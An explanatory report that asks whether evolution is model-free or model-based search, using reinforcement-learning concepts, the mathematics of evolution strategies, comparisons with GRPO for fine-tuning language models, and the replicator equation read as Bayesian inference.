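# Does evolution build models of its environment? Model-free and model-based search in evolution

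## What it means for a learner to have a model

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can learn to choose good actions by trying them and receiving rewards. The field grew out of control engineering and the psychology of animal learning. Researchers classify its methods by whether the learner predicts the results of its actions. A model-based learner has an internal representation of its environment, which it uses to make these predictions before acting. A model-free learner chooses actions using a record of what has brought rewards in the past.

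Evolution also produces good behaviour by trial and error. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Engineers have copied this procedure in evolutionary algorithms, which breed computer programs, designs and robot controllers. This report uses "evolutionary search" for both. We can ask whether the search process is model-free or model-based, and we can ask the same about the organism or controller it produces. The process is model-based if something in the cycle of variation, selection and inheritance predicts how the environment behaves. The organism or controller is model-based if it makes such predictions itself. The two answers can differ, since a person can predict a great deal when planning a journey even if the selection that shaped the human brain predicted nothing.

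The idea that organisms carry models is older than reinforcement learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recounts Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that living things survive by holding "working models" of the physical world in their minds, on which they can test an action before taking it. Reinforcement learning provides the terms to state this proposal precisely.

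### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose an animal is at a fork in a path, where left leads to food and right leads to water. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of experiments on rodents and people, describe problems of this sort with four elements. States are the situations the animal can be in, such as being at the fork, at the food or at the water. Actions are what it can do in a state. The transition function, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. At this fork the function is trivial, since left always leads to food. Reward is a number for the immediate worth of the state the animal has reached. Dolan and Dayan call it utility and point out that it depends on the animal's condition, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal. An experimenter can therefore change a reward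 without changing the path or anything else the animal has learned about.

A policy is the rule by which the animal acts. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each available action. The definition uses this history because an agent seldom sees the whole state of its surroundings at once. It doesn't limit how the agent computes the mapping, so a policy can be a fixed rule such as "always go left" or involve a long calculation before each action.

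The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy. A state can have high value without giving any reward itself, such as an empty corridor with food at the far end. Most methods also discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so food now counts for more than the same food later.

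### Learning without a model and with one

Q-learning is a standard model-free method. It stores one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action, as an estimate of the reward that will follow in the long run. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then revises the number:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. The last term is the largest current estimate for any action a′ in the new state. It is used in place of all the reward still to come, so the learner can update without waiting for the episode to end. A greedy Q-learner always takes the action with the largest estimate in its current state.

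Q(s, a) is a kind of prediction, though the name "model-free" can suggest otherwise. It is an estimate of how much reward will follow an action, with no information about what else will follow. An agent that has only the value for "left" has no record that food lies that way, so it cannot connect new information about the food with turning left. Dolan and Dayan describe such values as cached, meaning that they store past experience and that only further experience of the action can update them.

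A model-based agent keeps the transition function and the rewards separate and puts them together when it has to choose. In the simplest version, one-step lookahead, it computes a score for each action:

score(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s′) + γ V(s′) )

The sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, R(s′) is the reward for arriving there, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The agent takes the action with the highest score. To look further ahead, it replaces V(s′) with the same calculation starting from s′, and repeats this for each further step. The sum then becomes a search through a tree of possible futures. Planning means comparing the predicted outcomes of whole sequences of actions in this way.

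A model-based learner that searches ten steps ahead, with four actions available at each step, has more than a million branches to evaluate. Dolan and Dayan say that model-free control takes little computation, since it replaces calculation with memory, but uses experience inefficiently. They also treat the two methods as ends of a spectrum. A program may look a few moves ahead and then use a cached value for the position it reaches. In a scheme named Dyna, the learner uses a model to generate imaginary experience and trains its cached values on it, so that later choices are quick and need no search.

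### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Evolutionary search approaches the same problem by searching through the space of policies and evaluating a policy by running it. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treats reinforcement learning this way, and *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) surveys the methods. The evolution strategy is a simple example.

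Suppose the policy is a small neural network whose weights, a list of numbers, determine everything it does. The algorithm starts each generation with one list of weights. In the variation step, it makes, say, a hundred offspring by adding different random noise to copies of that list. In the evaluation step, it uses each offspring's weights to perform the whole task, and the total reward is that offspring's fitness. In the selection step, it keeps the twenty offspring with the highest fitness and shifts the original list towards their weights. The next generation starts from the shifted list. Some versions also widen or narrow the noise between generations. Genetic algorithms, an older family, keep a whole population of candidates and recombine pairs of them, but they go through the same cycle.

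Bai and colleagues draw the arrangement as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent observes, acts and receives rewards. In the outer loop, each generation of candidates replaces the last. In the basic method, the outer loop receives only one number per candidate from the inner loop, with no information about which states the agent passed through or which of its actions helped. If a controller is selected, every part of it shares the credit, including responses to situations that never arose. A Q-learner, by contrast, updates after each step and can credit the particular action. By this measure, the evolutionary loop extracts less from a lifetime of experience than even the simplest model-free learner does.

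Natural selection has no separate scoring step. The number of an organism's surviving offspring is both the score and the selection. Nobody sets the amount of variation or decides when to stop. Information still flows in a similar way, because the details of an organism's life affect the genes of the next generation mainly through how many descendants the organism leaves.

### Process and product, environment and fitness

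Either, both or neither of the two loops can use a model. A population of fixed reflexes has no model in either loop. An engineer can use an evolution strategy to tune the weights of a chess program that searches ahead through a tree of moves. The program plans using a model of chess, while the strategy tunes it using only win rates. Conversely, an engineer can train a table of cached values inside a simulator, as in Dyna, and then discard the simulator. The table was made using a model but contains no transitions. So we can't infer whether a process used a model from whether its product does, or vice versa.

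Models also differ in what they predict. An environment model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A fitness model takes a candidate and predicts its score. For example, an engineer who wants to run fewer trials may fit a statistical curve to the scores of past candidates and use it to estimate how a new one would do. A fitness model doesn't show why a candidate should score well, because it combines the path, the food and the value of the food into a single number.

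The difference between an environment model and a fitness model matters when something changes. If the food at the end of the left-hand path goes bad, an agent with an environment model can set the reward for food to zero and keep the rest of the model. A fitness model fitted to earlier scores has no separate value for food, so the learner must run new trials and refit it.

Some search processes store something short of either. Bai and colleagues describe a widely used evolution strategy, covariance matrix adaptation, which adjusts the shape of its random noise as it runs so that offspring vary more along some directions than others. The adjusted shape holds information about where good candidates have been, but none about what a controller will encounter when it acts.

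### Three tests for having a model

Researchers disagree about how much it takes for a system to count as having a model of its environment. Zhu finds the term "world model" ambiguous and defines it broadly as any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. He adds that one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also finds no consensus. It says some writers treat a model chiefly as a way to understand the present situation, while others treat it as a way to predict the next one, and it adds that a useful model must also cover how the environment changes when the agent intervenes. Mathematical proofs about internal models use their own definitions, so it helps to say which definition a system meets.

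By the weakest test, decoding, a system has a model if an observer can work out facts about the environment from the system's internal states. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, so anyone who measures the bend can tell the temperature. Living things pass this test easily. A zoologist who knew nothing of the Arctic could infer snowy winters from the genes that turn a hare's coat white. But the observer may be supplying most of the inference. Decoding shows that information is present, and a system can carry information that plays no part in anything it does.

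Prediction is a stricter test, because the system itself must give correct answers about cases it has not encountered. A tide-predicting machine passes, since it gives the height of the water on future dates. The test must specify what the system predicts. A fitness model passes for scores, and a Q-learner built on a neural network may estimate values quite well in states it has never visited. Neither result shows that the system has an environment model, which must predict what happens next, including in response to an action.

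The most demanding test is whether the system uses its predictions to choose what to do. The tide machine fails it, because it only predicts. Only this test matches the definition of model-based control. It is also the hardest to apply from outside, because behaviour under familiar conditions may not show whether a system passes. Imagine two players of noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations before each move, and the other looks up its move in a table that somebody filled in beforehand. They play identically, so an observer can tell them apart only by changing the rules and seeing which one adjusts.

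### Food, water and a change of value

In the fork example, food is worth 1 and water 0.5, and each trip ends when the animal arrives. Every learner has learned from long experience to go left, but now the food becomes worthless.

A model-based agent that learns of this away from the fork changes one entry in its model, R(food), from 1 to 0. At its next choice, it looks ahead, scores left at 0 and right at 0.5, and goes right without needing another trip to the left.

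A greedy Q-learner starts with estimates of 1 for left and 0.5 for right, and the news about food changes neither. It goes left again and receives nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no later reward to count, each such visit reduces the estimate for left to 0.8 of its previous value. After three visits the estimate is 0.51, still just above the 0.5 for water. After the fourth it is 0.41 (0.8 to the fourth power), and the agent turns right on the next trip. The number of visits depends on the learning rate, and would be seven at a rate of 0.1 and one at a rate of 1, where each new experience replaces the old estimate. At any learning rate, the Q-learner needs at least one unrewarded visit before it switches, whereas the model-based agent needs none.

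Now suppose each animal in a population has a fixed policy: it is born to go either left or right and cannot learn. Each leaves offspring in proportion to 0.5 plus the worth of what it reaches. While the food is good, left-goers leave 1.5 times as many offspring as right-goers, which keeps right-goers rare, say at 1 per cent. Once the food is worthless, right-goers leave twice as many offspring as left-goers, so their odds against left-goers start at 1 to 99 and double each generation. The odds are 64 to 99 after six generations and 128 to 99 after seven, when right-goers become the majority at about 56 per cent.

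Each animal in this population went the same way all its life, and right-goers became more common because fewer left-goers had descendants. The delay also depends on which variants were already present. If one in ten thousand animals had been right-goers, the changeover would have taken fourteen generations, and if none had been, it would have had to wait for a mutation. Like the Q-learner, the population shifts only after bad results have come in, which are wasted trips for the Q-learner and lost offspring for the population.

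Psychologists use this contrast in an experiment called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to perform an action for food, then reduce the food's value outside the task, either by feeding the animal until it wants no more or by making the food unpalatable. Then they return the animal to the task and watch whether it performs the action less. Dolan and Dayan stress that the test should take place in extinction, which means that the action no longer produces food. If it still did, a model-free animal could learn the action's lower value from the food it received during the test. Without food, every animal eventually performs the action less, so the experimenters compare the animals whose food was devalued with others whose food kept its value. A difference between the groups at the very start of the test can only come from something the animals already knew.

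An experimenter can also change the transitions and leave the rewards alone. In contingency degradation, the food starts to arrive just as often whether or not the animal acts. Dolan and Dayan describe a two-step task for human subjects that relies on rare transitions instead. Each of two first choices usually leads to its own second stage and occasionally to the other's. Suppose a choice leads to its less likely stage and a reward follows. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat that choice because reward followed it, while a model-based learner becomes less likely to repeat it because the other choice leads to that stage more often.

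Devaluation tests can mislead in two ways. An agent that carries on as before after devaluation may have a good model but not consult it, as seems to happen in animals after long practice. An immediate switch is strong evidence of a model only if the change is new to the lineage as well as to the individual. If food on the left had gone bad every few years for thousands of generations, selection could have produced a fixed rule to go right whenever food has recently caused illness. An animal born with that rule would switch at once without predicting anything. Pressing a lever for sugar pellets is a better test than turning left for food partly because the laboratory rat's wild ancestors never encountered levers.

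## The case that evolution uses no model

An inborn rule for avoiding food that has recently caused illness can spread simply because animals that happen to have it leave more offspring. People who consider evolution model-free think all adaptation works this way.

The argument that evolution uses no model has three parts. First, selection depends on the offspring that organisms have actually left. A trait that would save the lineage in a drought next century gives no advantage now, and selection may remove it if it slightly reduces reproduction in wet years. Second, mutations arise without regard to what would help. A bacterium that survives a new antibiotic is typically resistant because of a mutation that would have occurred without the drug. Third, selection can test a design only in a living organism, which may die if the design is bad, whereas an engineer can reject a bridge on paper.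 A process with a model of its environment could improve on any of these by favouring traits suited to coming conditions, proposing promising mutations or discarding bad designs before they are built.

Some changes to an organism are far more likely than others, and a population's genes carry information about past environments, which some theorists compare to the beliefs of a Bayesian learner. Defenders of the model-free view can accept both points. They deny only that anything in the process uses this information to predict outcomes.

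### A gradient without states or actions

The argument is easier to check for an evolution strategy, because the update rule contains every quantity the algorithm uses. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple version that later work has built on.

Let θ be the list of weights in a policy network, and F(θ) the total reward from one episode with those weights. F may have no usable slope, since a tiny change in the weights can make a robot fall over. The algorithm therefore maximises the average of F over a cloud of nearby weights:

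J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ]

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, σ sets the width of the cloud, and E means the average over draws of ε. To find which way to move θ, write x for the perturbed weights θ + σε and p(x; θ) for their probability density, which is a bell curve centred on θ:

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x; θ) dx

Now θ appears only in p, so we can differentiate p and leave F alone. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

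∇J(θ) = ∫ F(x) p(x; θ) ∇log p(x; θ) dx

For a bell curve, ∇log p is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[ F(θ + σε) ε ]

The algorithm estimates this average from n random draws and moves θ in the direction of the result:

estimate = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Take a policy with a single weight, σ = 0.1 and two draws, +1 and −1. If the scores are 12 and 10, the estimate is (12 − 10)/(2 × 0.1) = 10, so the algorithm increases the weight.

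The formula contains no state, action or transition. All three affect the value of F, but the algorithm uses only that value. Two robots with the same total reward have the same influence on the update, even if one stumbled at the start and the other at the end.

Salimans and colleagues compare this with the policy gradient, a model-free method that adds randomness to the actions instead of the weights. In standard notation, it averages the following quantity over episodes, where R is the total reward and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ:

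R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

This expression contains states and actions but not the transition function, which drops out when we differentiate because it doesn't depend on the policy's weights. So both methods can work without a model of transitions, but only the evolution strategy also works without a record of what the agent did.

Doing without that record can help. The policy-gradient sum has one term for each step, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the episode's length, while the variance of the corresponding term in the evolution strategy doesn't depend on the number of steps. Salimans and colleagues trained players of the video game Pong that chose an action every frame, or every second, third or fourth frame, and each version learned in around 100 updates.

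Population genetics has a close counterpart to the formula. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Alan Robertson and George Price independently showed that selection changes a trait's average by the genetic covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an organism's fitness divided by the population's average. E[Fε] is also a covariance, between score and perturbation, because ε averages zero. In the example of the fork in the path, suppose the food is worthless and half the organisms go left and half go right. Those that go right then have a relative fitness of 4/3, and those that go left have 2/3. The covariance between going right and relative fitness is 1/6, so the share that goes right rises from 1/2 to 2/3. We can calculate this without knowing what lies at the end of either path.

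It seems right to object that an estimated slope is a small fitness model, because it predicts how slightly different weights would score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the estimate approaches the true local slope of F in large networks if the noise is narrow enough for the number of weights. But the slope predicts only scores, and only near the present weights, and the basic algorithm discards it after one step.

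### What three learners keep from one episode

If a robot walks for 1,000 steps and then falls, a learner that builds a model of the environment can keep 1,000 transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If two episodes passed through the same state, the learner can later join the start of one to the end of the other and predict a route that the robot has never taken.

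A Q-learner computes 1,000 prediction errors from the same walk, each the difference between an old estimate and the new evidence. It uses each error to adjust its estimate for the action it just took. It can then discard the transition, though this leaves it unable to reconstruct the route afterwards.

An evolution strategy keeps one score per episode, and an algorithm that only picks survivors keeps even less. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose twenty survivors from a hundred candidates, so the choice carries at most 69 bits of information. With one episode per candidate, that is less than one bit per episode.

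Crediting single actions, as a Q-learner does, also makes the problem smaller. The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* points out that learning what to do in each state need not get exponentially harder as the number of states grows. With twenty states and two actions in each, there are over a million possible policies but only forty state-action pairs to learn about.

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 exaggerates the practical difference, though. A Q-learner's early errors are unreliable because it computes them from estimates that are still wrong, while the single score is a true measurement of the whole episode. On Atari video games, the evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues tested needed between three and ten times as much data to match A3C, which uses a value function. Its final scores were better in 23 games and worse in 28. In simulated robot control, it needed 7.9 times as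 many steps to reach the final performance of TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on a two-legged walker, but only 0.3 times as many on a swimmer. Each episode also took about two thirds less computation, because the method doesn't calculate gradients through the network. A3C and TRPO are both model-free, so these results don't show how an evolution strategy would compare with a learner that plans.

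### Is evolution even model-free?

In a 2022 online debate about whether evolution is a good analogy for training AI, one participant made the stronger claim that evolution is "not even model-free RL". On this account, model-free reinforcement learning trains a network to estimate the value of states or actions, whereas evolution estimates no values and favours genotypes that reproduce more. The participant raised the contrast to argue that AI systems with separate models should carry their goals over to new conditions better than directly selected policies do.

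Another participant objected that evolution never selected people's decisions. It produced brains that learn, and the same brain would decide differently after a different upbringing. The reply was that "policy" means all of an organism's behaviour, including how it learns. Selection can then favour a brain that models the world accurately, but only because the organism leaves more offspring.

This definition of model-free learning is narrower than ordinary usage. Surveys of reinforcement learning commonly divide methods into those that search for a good value function and those that search directly for a good policy. Evolutionary methods belong to the second group. Researchers usually count direct policy search as model-free if it uses no model of the environment.

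If model-free reinforcement learning had to include a trained value function, the requirement would exclude evolution, but it would also exclude group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method for training language models. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. The method scores the answers, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) classes GRPO as reinforcement learning and notes that it removes the need for a critic, the separate network that estimates values in some older methods.

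If the group's average counts as a rough estimate of value, it counts for evolution as well, because evolutionary methods can use an average in the same way. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proposes an evolution strategy that subtracts from each candidate's score the average score of the other candidates. Relative fitness in biology also compares an organism with its population.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning raises a more useful objection, which is that evolutionary methods ignore that a policy is a function from states to actions, and "do not notice which states an individual passes through during its lifetime". Sutton and Barto accept that this information can mislead, for example when an agent misperceives its state, but they expect it to usually make the search more efficient. This objection does distinguish GRPO from an evolution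 strategy, because GRPO uses the model's actions. It adjusts the probability of each piece of text in an answer, even though every piece gets the same credit. Evolution is therefore model-free in the broad sense, but it uses less information from each lifetime than most model-free reinforcement learning does.

### Selection, control and the missing map

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use the word "optimiser" for two different kinds of process, which he distinguishes with examples rather than a formal definition. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, since it has one flight and keeps steering towards more heat. Selection tries out candidates and keeps the best. Someone with a device that could jump to any point in space and back could find the missile's target by selection.

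Demski treats evolution as a clear case of selection. One reader replied that it has most of the features he associates with control. Each generation has to start from the one before, so most possible organisms are out of reach, and a lineage can't go back to an ancestor that has died out. Evolution also has no final product separate from the living population. The reader described it as operating on the territory, with no map. He conceded that evolution tries many variants in parallel, which a missile can't do.

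Evolution can be described as both selection and control, since it compares candidates but does so during a history that it can't rerun. Either process can work with or without a model. A chess program selects among moves using a model of the game, while an evolution strategy can select among controllers without one. A thermostat controls a room with no model of how the room heats up, but an engineer could design a heating controller that has one. The absence of a map supports the model-free view, because without one evolution can test an organism only by letting it live.

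Evolutionary algorithms don't always have this limitation. Salimans and colleagues trained their robot controllers in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how a body moves. The episodes run in the simulator, but the update rule doesn't use its equations. But if an engineer evolves a controller in the simulator and then installs it in a physical robot, the simulator and the algorithm together have used an environment model, because the engineer has rejected thousands of bad controllers without breaking a robot. The engineer can also save old generations and return to them, whereas natural selection can't return to past generations or test organisms in a simulator first.

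### What evolution strategies can now do

For years, few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on large language models, which have billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They started with models already trained on large amounts of text and used only thirty candidates per generation, whereas earlier work had used a thousand or more on much smaller networks. Averaged across the models, the evolution strategy improved accuracy by 36.4 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for GRPO and 17.9 per cent for PPO, an older method that uses a critic. In most cases it matched them with less than a fifth as many training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that adding noise once, to the weights, helps because the other methods add noise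 at every piece of text and so get a less reliable signal from long answers.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to the evolution strategy. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same strategy with GRPO on two small models and four sets of mathematical problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight pairings. Most of the gaps were only a few percentage points, but on Countdown one model reached 37.6 per cent with GRPO and 15.2 per cent with the evolution strategy. Hoy and colleagues used a larger model, and after 300 generations the evolution strategy was ahead on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Abdi and colleagues think that differences in how researchers implement and tune GRPO may explain such conflicts. On this evidence, neither method is reliably better at the task it trains on.

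In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, the evolution strategy moved a model's weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. It left only 2 to 4 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, compared with about 88 per cent for GRPO. Hoy and colleagues attribute the difference to a random walk. A weight that has no effect on the task still receives random noise in every candidate, and the update moves it according to scores that depend on other weights. If d is the number of such weights, T the number of generations, N the population size and α the step size, the squared distance they travel grows in proportion to α²dT/N. The measured distances fit this prediction closely, as we would expect if every weight in a candidate shares the credit for one score.

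These unneeded changes can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues tested a model on everyday reasoning while it trained on Countdown. With the evolution strategy, the model's reasoning score fell about 10 per cent from its peak, and kept falling after its Countdown score levelled off. With GRPO, the reasoning score stayed steady. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results after training on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy lowered a general-knowledge score by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy raised the score by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

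Much of the recent progress comes from reducing the computation each trial needs. Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each table of weights by multiplying two much smaller tables. The computer can then share most of its work across candidates, which speeds up training about a hundredfold when the model has a billion weights and the population is large. When they used it to train a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 13 to 30 per cent.

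Kaya and Hashemi examined how much this shortcut harms the search. They built a case where the simplest version of EGGROLL moves away from the best solution even when it starts very close to it. In wide networks, however, the shortcut adds little random error, raising the variance by only 0.098 per cent for a table 4,096 weights wide. EGGROLL normally tests each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards. Kaya and Hashemi's alternative tests each direction once and compares the result with the rest of the population. Given the same training time, this alternative clearly beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and was never clearly worse.

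The starting models in all these fine-tuning experiments had already learned from text by other means, so the search only had to adjust abilities that were largely present. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch. With 1,048,576 candidates per generation, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network with the same number of layers, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. The two networks had different designs, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. A population of two did far worse on the same text, and the largest population took about 180 times as many hours of computing as gradient descent.

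## The case that a population carries a model of its past

Selection discards almost everything about an organism's life, but its effects accumulate in the population. If cold winters have killed thin-coated animals for a thousand generations, nearly all the survivors' descendants have thick coats. Some theorists treat this accumulation as learning, and the proportions of different types in a population as its beliefs about the environment. They start from the fact that the standard equation for selection mathematically matches Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities from evidence.

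### Selection as Bayes' rule

Suppose a population contains several types that breed true. Type i makes up a fraction xᵢ of the population, and each of its members leaves wᵢ offspring on average. To find its share of the next generation, we multiply its present share by its fitness and divide by the average fitness of the whole population, w̄:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ wᵢ / w̄, where w̄ = Σ xₖ wₖ

This is the discrete replicator equation. Bayes' rule applies to a set of competing hypotheses. Each has a prior probability P(Hᵢ), which is how probable it seemed before the evidence E arrived, and a likelihood P(E | Hᵢ), which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The revised or posterior probability is

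P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E), where P(E) = Σ P(Hₖ) P(E | Hₖ)

If we put frequencies in place of priors, fitnesses in place of likelihoods and average fitness in place of P(E), we get the replicator equation. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, noticed this independently. Here is one generation with three types:

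| Type | Frequency (prior) | Fitness (likelihood) | Product | New frequency (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The products add up to 1.7, the average fitness, and dividing each product by 1.7 gives the last column. If the fitnesses stay the same for another generation, the frequencies become 0.14, 0.34 and 0.51. Type C, once the rarest, is now the majority, just as an unlikely hypothesis can become the most probable after the same kind of evidence is observed twice. A fitness of 3 can't be a probability, but only the ratios between fitnesses affect the result, so likelihoods of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give the same posteriors.

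The same rule applies to the animals at the fork in the path. Once the food was worthless, the odds that an animal went right doubled every generation, just as a Bayesian reasoner's odds on a hypothesis double whenever new evidence is twice as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative.

Campbell draws the strongest conclusion in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*. He defines Bayesian inference as any process that involves a Bayesian update, so he counts natural selection as a case of it. He considers a genotype a model of the world, and the organism that grows from it an experiment that tests the model. He points to a device Francis Galton built for a lecture on heredity in 1877. Beads representing the parents fall past a divider shaped like a fitness curve, which removes some, and those left represent the surviving offspring. Statisticians have since used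 the same device to teach Bayes' theorem.

Campbell also reports that Steven Frank disagrees. Frank's own equations for selection have the Bayesian form, but he regards the match as an analogy that has added little to anyone's understanding of selection.

### What the hypotheses are about

The mathematics is correct, so the disagreement is over what it means. In ordinary inference, a hypothesis is a claim about the world, such as "winters here are cold". In the replicator equation, the hypothesis is instead the type of a single individual, as Akyıldız (2017) explains in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*. The 0.35 for type C is therefore a probability about the population rather than the winter, since it is the chance that an animal picked at random from the new generation is type C.

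If thick coats had spread because they protected against biting flies, the same fitnesses would have produced the same frequencies. So the population passes the decoding test only if the observer already knows what thick coats are for.

The match also holds for things that nobody would call learners. Suppose three savings accounts hold £50, £30 and £20, and over some period the first stays level, the second doubles and the third triples. Their shares of the total become 0.29, 0.35 and 0.35. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that any process of proportional growth has this form once it is rescaled to add up to one. He also stresses that Shalizi showed only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not that everything obeying the equation is Bayesian.

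Even if the equation describes learning, it doesn't show which kind. In its continuous form, the logarithm of a type's frequency grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) interprets this difference as the rate at which evidence for a hypothesis accumulates. But it also cites earlier work by Börgers and Sarin, and by Sato and Crutchfield, showing that the same dynamics describe agents learning by trial and error. Since the equation also fits trial-and-error learning, which needs no model, it can't be evidence that evolution is model-based.

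### What the match leaves out

The replicator equation describes selection alone, in a population so large that chance averages out. Real populations also have mutation and random drift, and the fitness of one type often depends on how common the others are.

Without mutation, a type that is absent stays absent, however useful it would be, just as a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never come to believe it. We can add mutation as a second step after selection. Let x̃ⱼ be the frequency of type j after selection, and Qⱼᵢ the fraction of type j's offspring that turn out as type i:

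xᵢ′ = Σ x̃ⱼ Qⱼᵢ

Suppose 1 per cent of each type's offspring mutate into each of the other two types. In the example, type A then ends the generation at 0.295 instead of 0.294, and the other two lose a little. Mutation has moved the frequencies back towards equality without new evidence, which Bayes' rule alone never does.

Iacovacci takes this as a reason to give up the Bayesian reading, but it seems more accurate to say that mutation changes it. Akyıldız showed that selection and mutation together match a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking something that changes but can't be observed directly. An air-traffic computer, for example, uses a table of how likely each movement is to predict where an aircraft has moved, then corrects the prediction with the next radar reading. Mutation corresponds to the prediction and selection to the correction. But an engineer chose the table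 to describe how aircraft move, whereas there is no general reason for mutation rates to describe how environments change. A lineage whose mutation rates did so would carry something close to a model of its surroundings.

Drift is harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating, which never discards the best-supported hypothesis by chance. If the next generation of A, B and C had only ten members, drawn at random in proportion to the frequencies in the last column of the table, type C, the fittest, would vanish about once in eighty trials.

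A type's fitness can also depend on how common it is. If left-goers have to share the food at the end of their path, each gets less as more animals go left. But a hypothesis doesn't become less likely because many people believe it. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as the special case of the replicator equation in which each type's fitness doesn't depend on the mix of types in the population.

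Iacovacci proposes that evolution resembles a different kind of inference, the controlled experiment. When a bacterium differs from its parent by a single mutation, the parent serves as the control, and the difference in their fitness measures the mutation's effect. He works this out for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, where selection retains the mutations that do no harm. This account gives mutation the central role it lacks in the Bayesian reading. But each experiment measures only a mutation's effect on fitness and requires a living mutant, so the result is still a record of trials.

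### How development can store past environments

Gene frequencies only record which types have done well. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) treats this as remembering, the kind of learning that doesn't extend to new cases, and accepts that natural selection can obviously do it. The more ambitious claim is that evolution can also generalise, by shaping how mutations affect the body.

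As a body develops, its genes switch one another on and off in a network. Suppose an insect lineage repeatedly meets environments where it needs both wings and strong flight muscles, and others where it needs neither. A mutation that strengthens the link between the wing genes and the muscle genes helps in both cases, because it makes the two traits appear together reliably. Selection can therefore favour the link for its immediate benefit. Many generations later, a mutation that switches on the wings will switch on the muscles too. The mutation is still random, but its effect on the body follows a pattern set by past environments.

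Artificial neural networks that learn by association similarly strengthen the connections between units that are active together. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue that selection on developmental links is equivalent to this kind of learning, with fitness acting as the reward. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry extended the argument in a 2016 article. By Iacovacci's account, they held that a system's capacity to learn grows as evolution makes it more complex.

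Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether changing environments leave such a memory. They evolved small electronic circuits on a computer, each with four inputs (x, y, w and z) and one output. A circuit's fitness was the share of the sixteen possible inputs for which it gave the right answer. The goals had the same structure but combined different parts. For example, one was "x and y differ, or w and z differ", and another was "x and y are the same, or w and z differ". Each run lasted 100,000 generations. Some populations evolved towards a single goal throughout, while for others the goal changed every 20 generations.

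After a few thousand generations, the circuits with changing goals often adapted to a change of goal within a single generation, with one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved towards a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt and needed about five times as many mutations. In the circuits with changing goals, a few positions in the genome had become switches, where one mutation replaced one working part with another.

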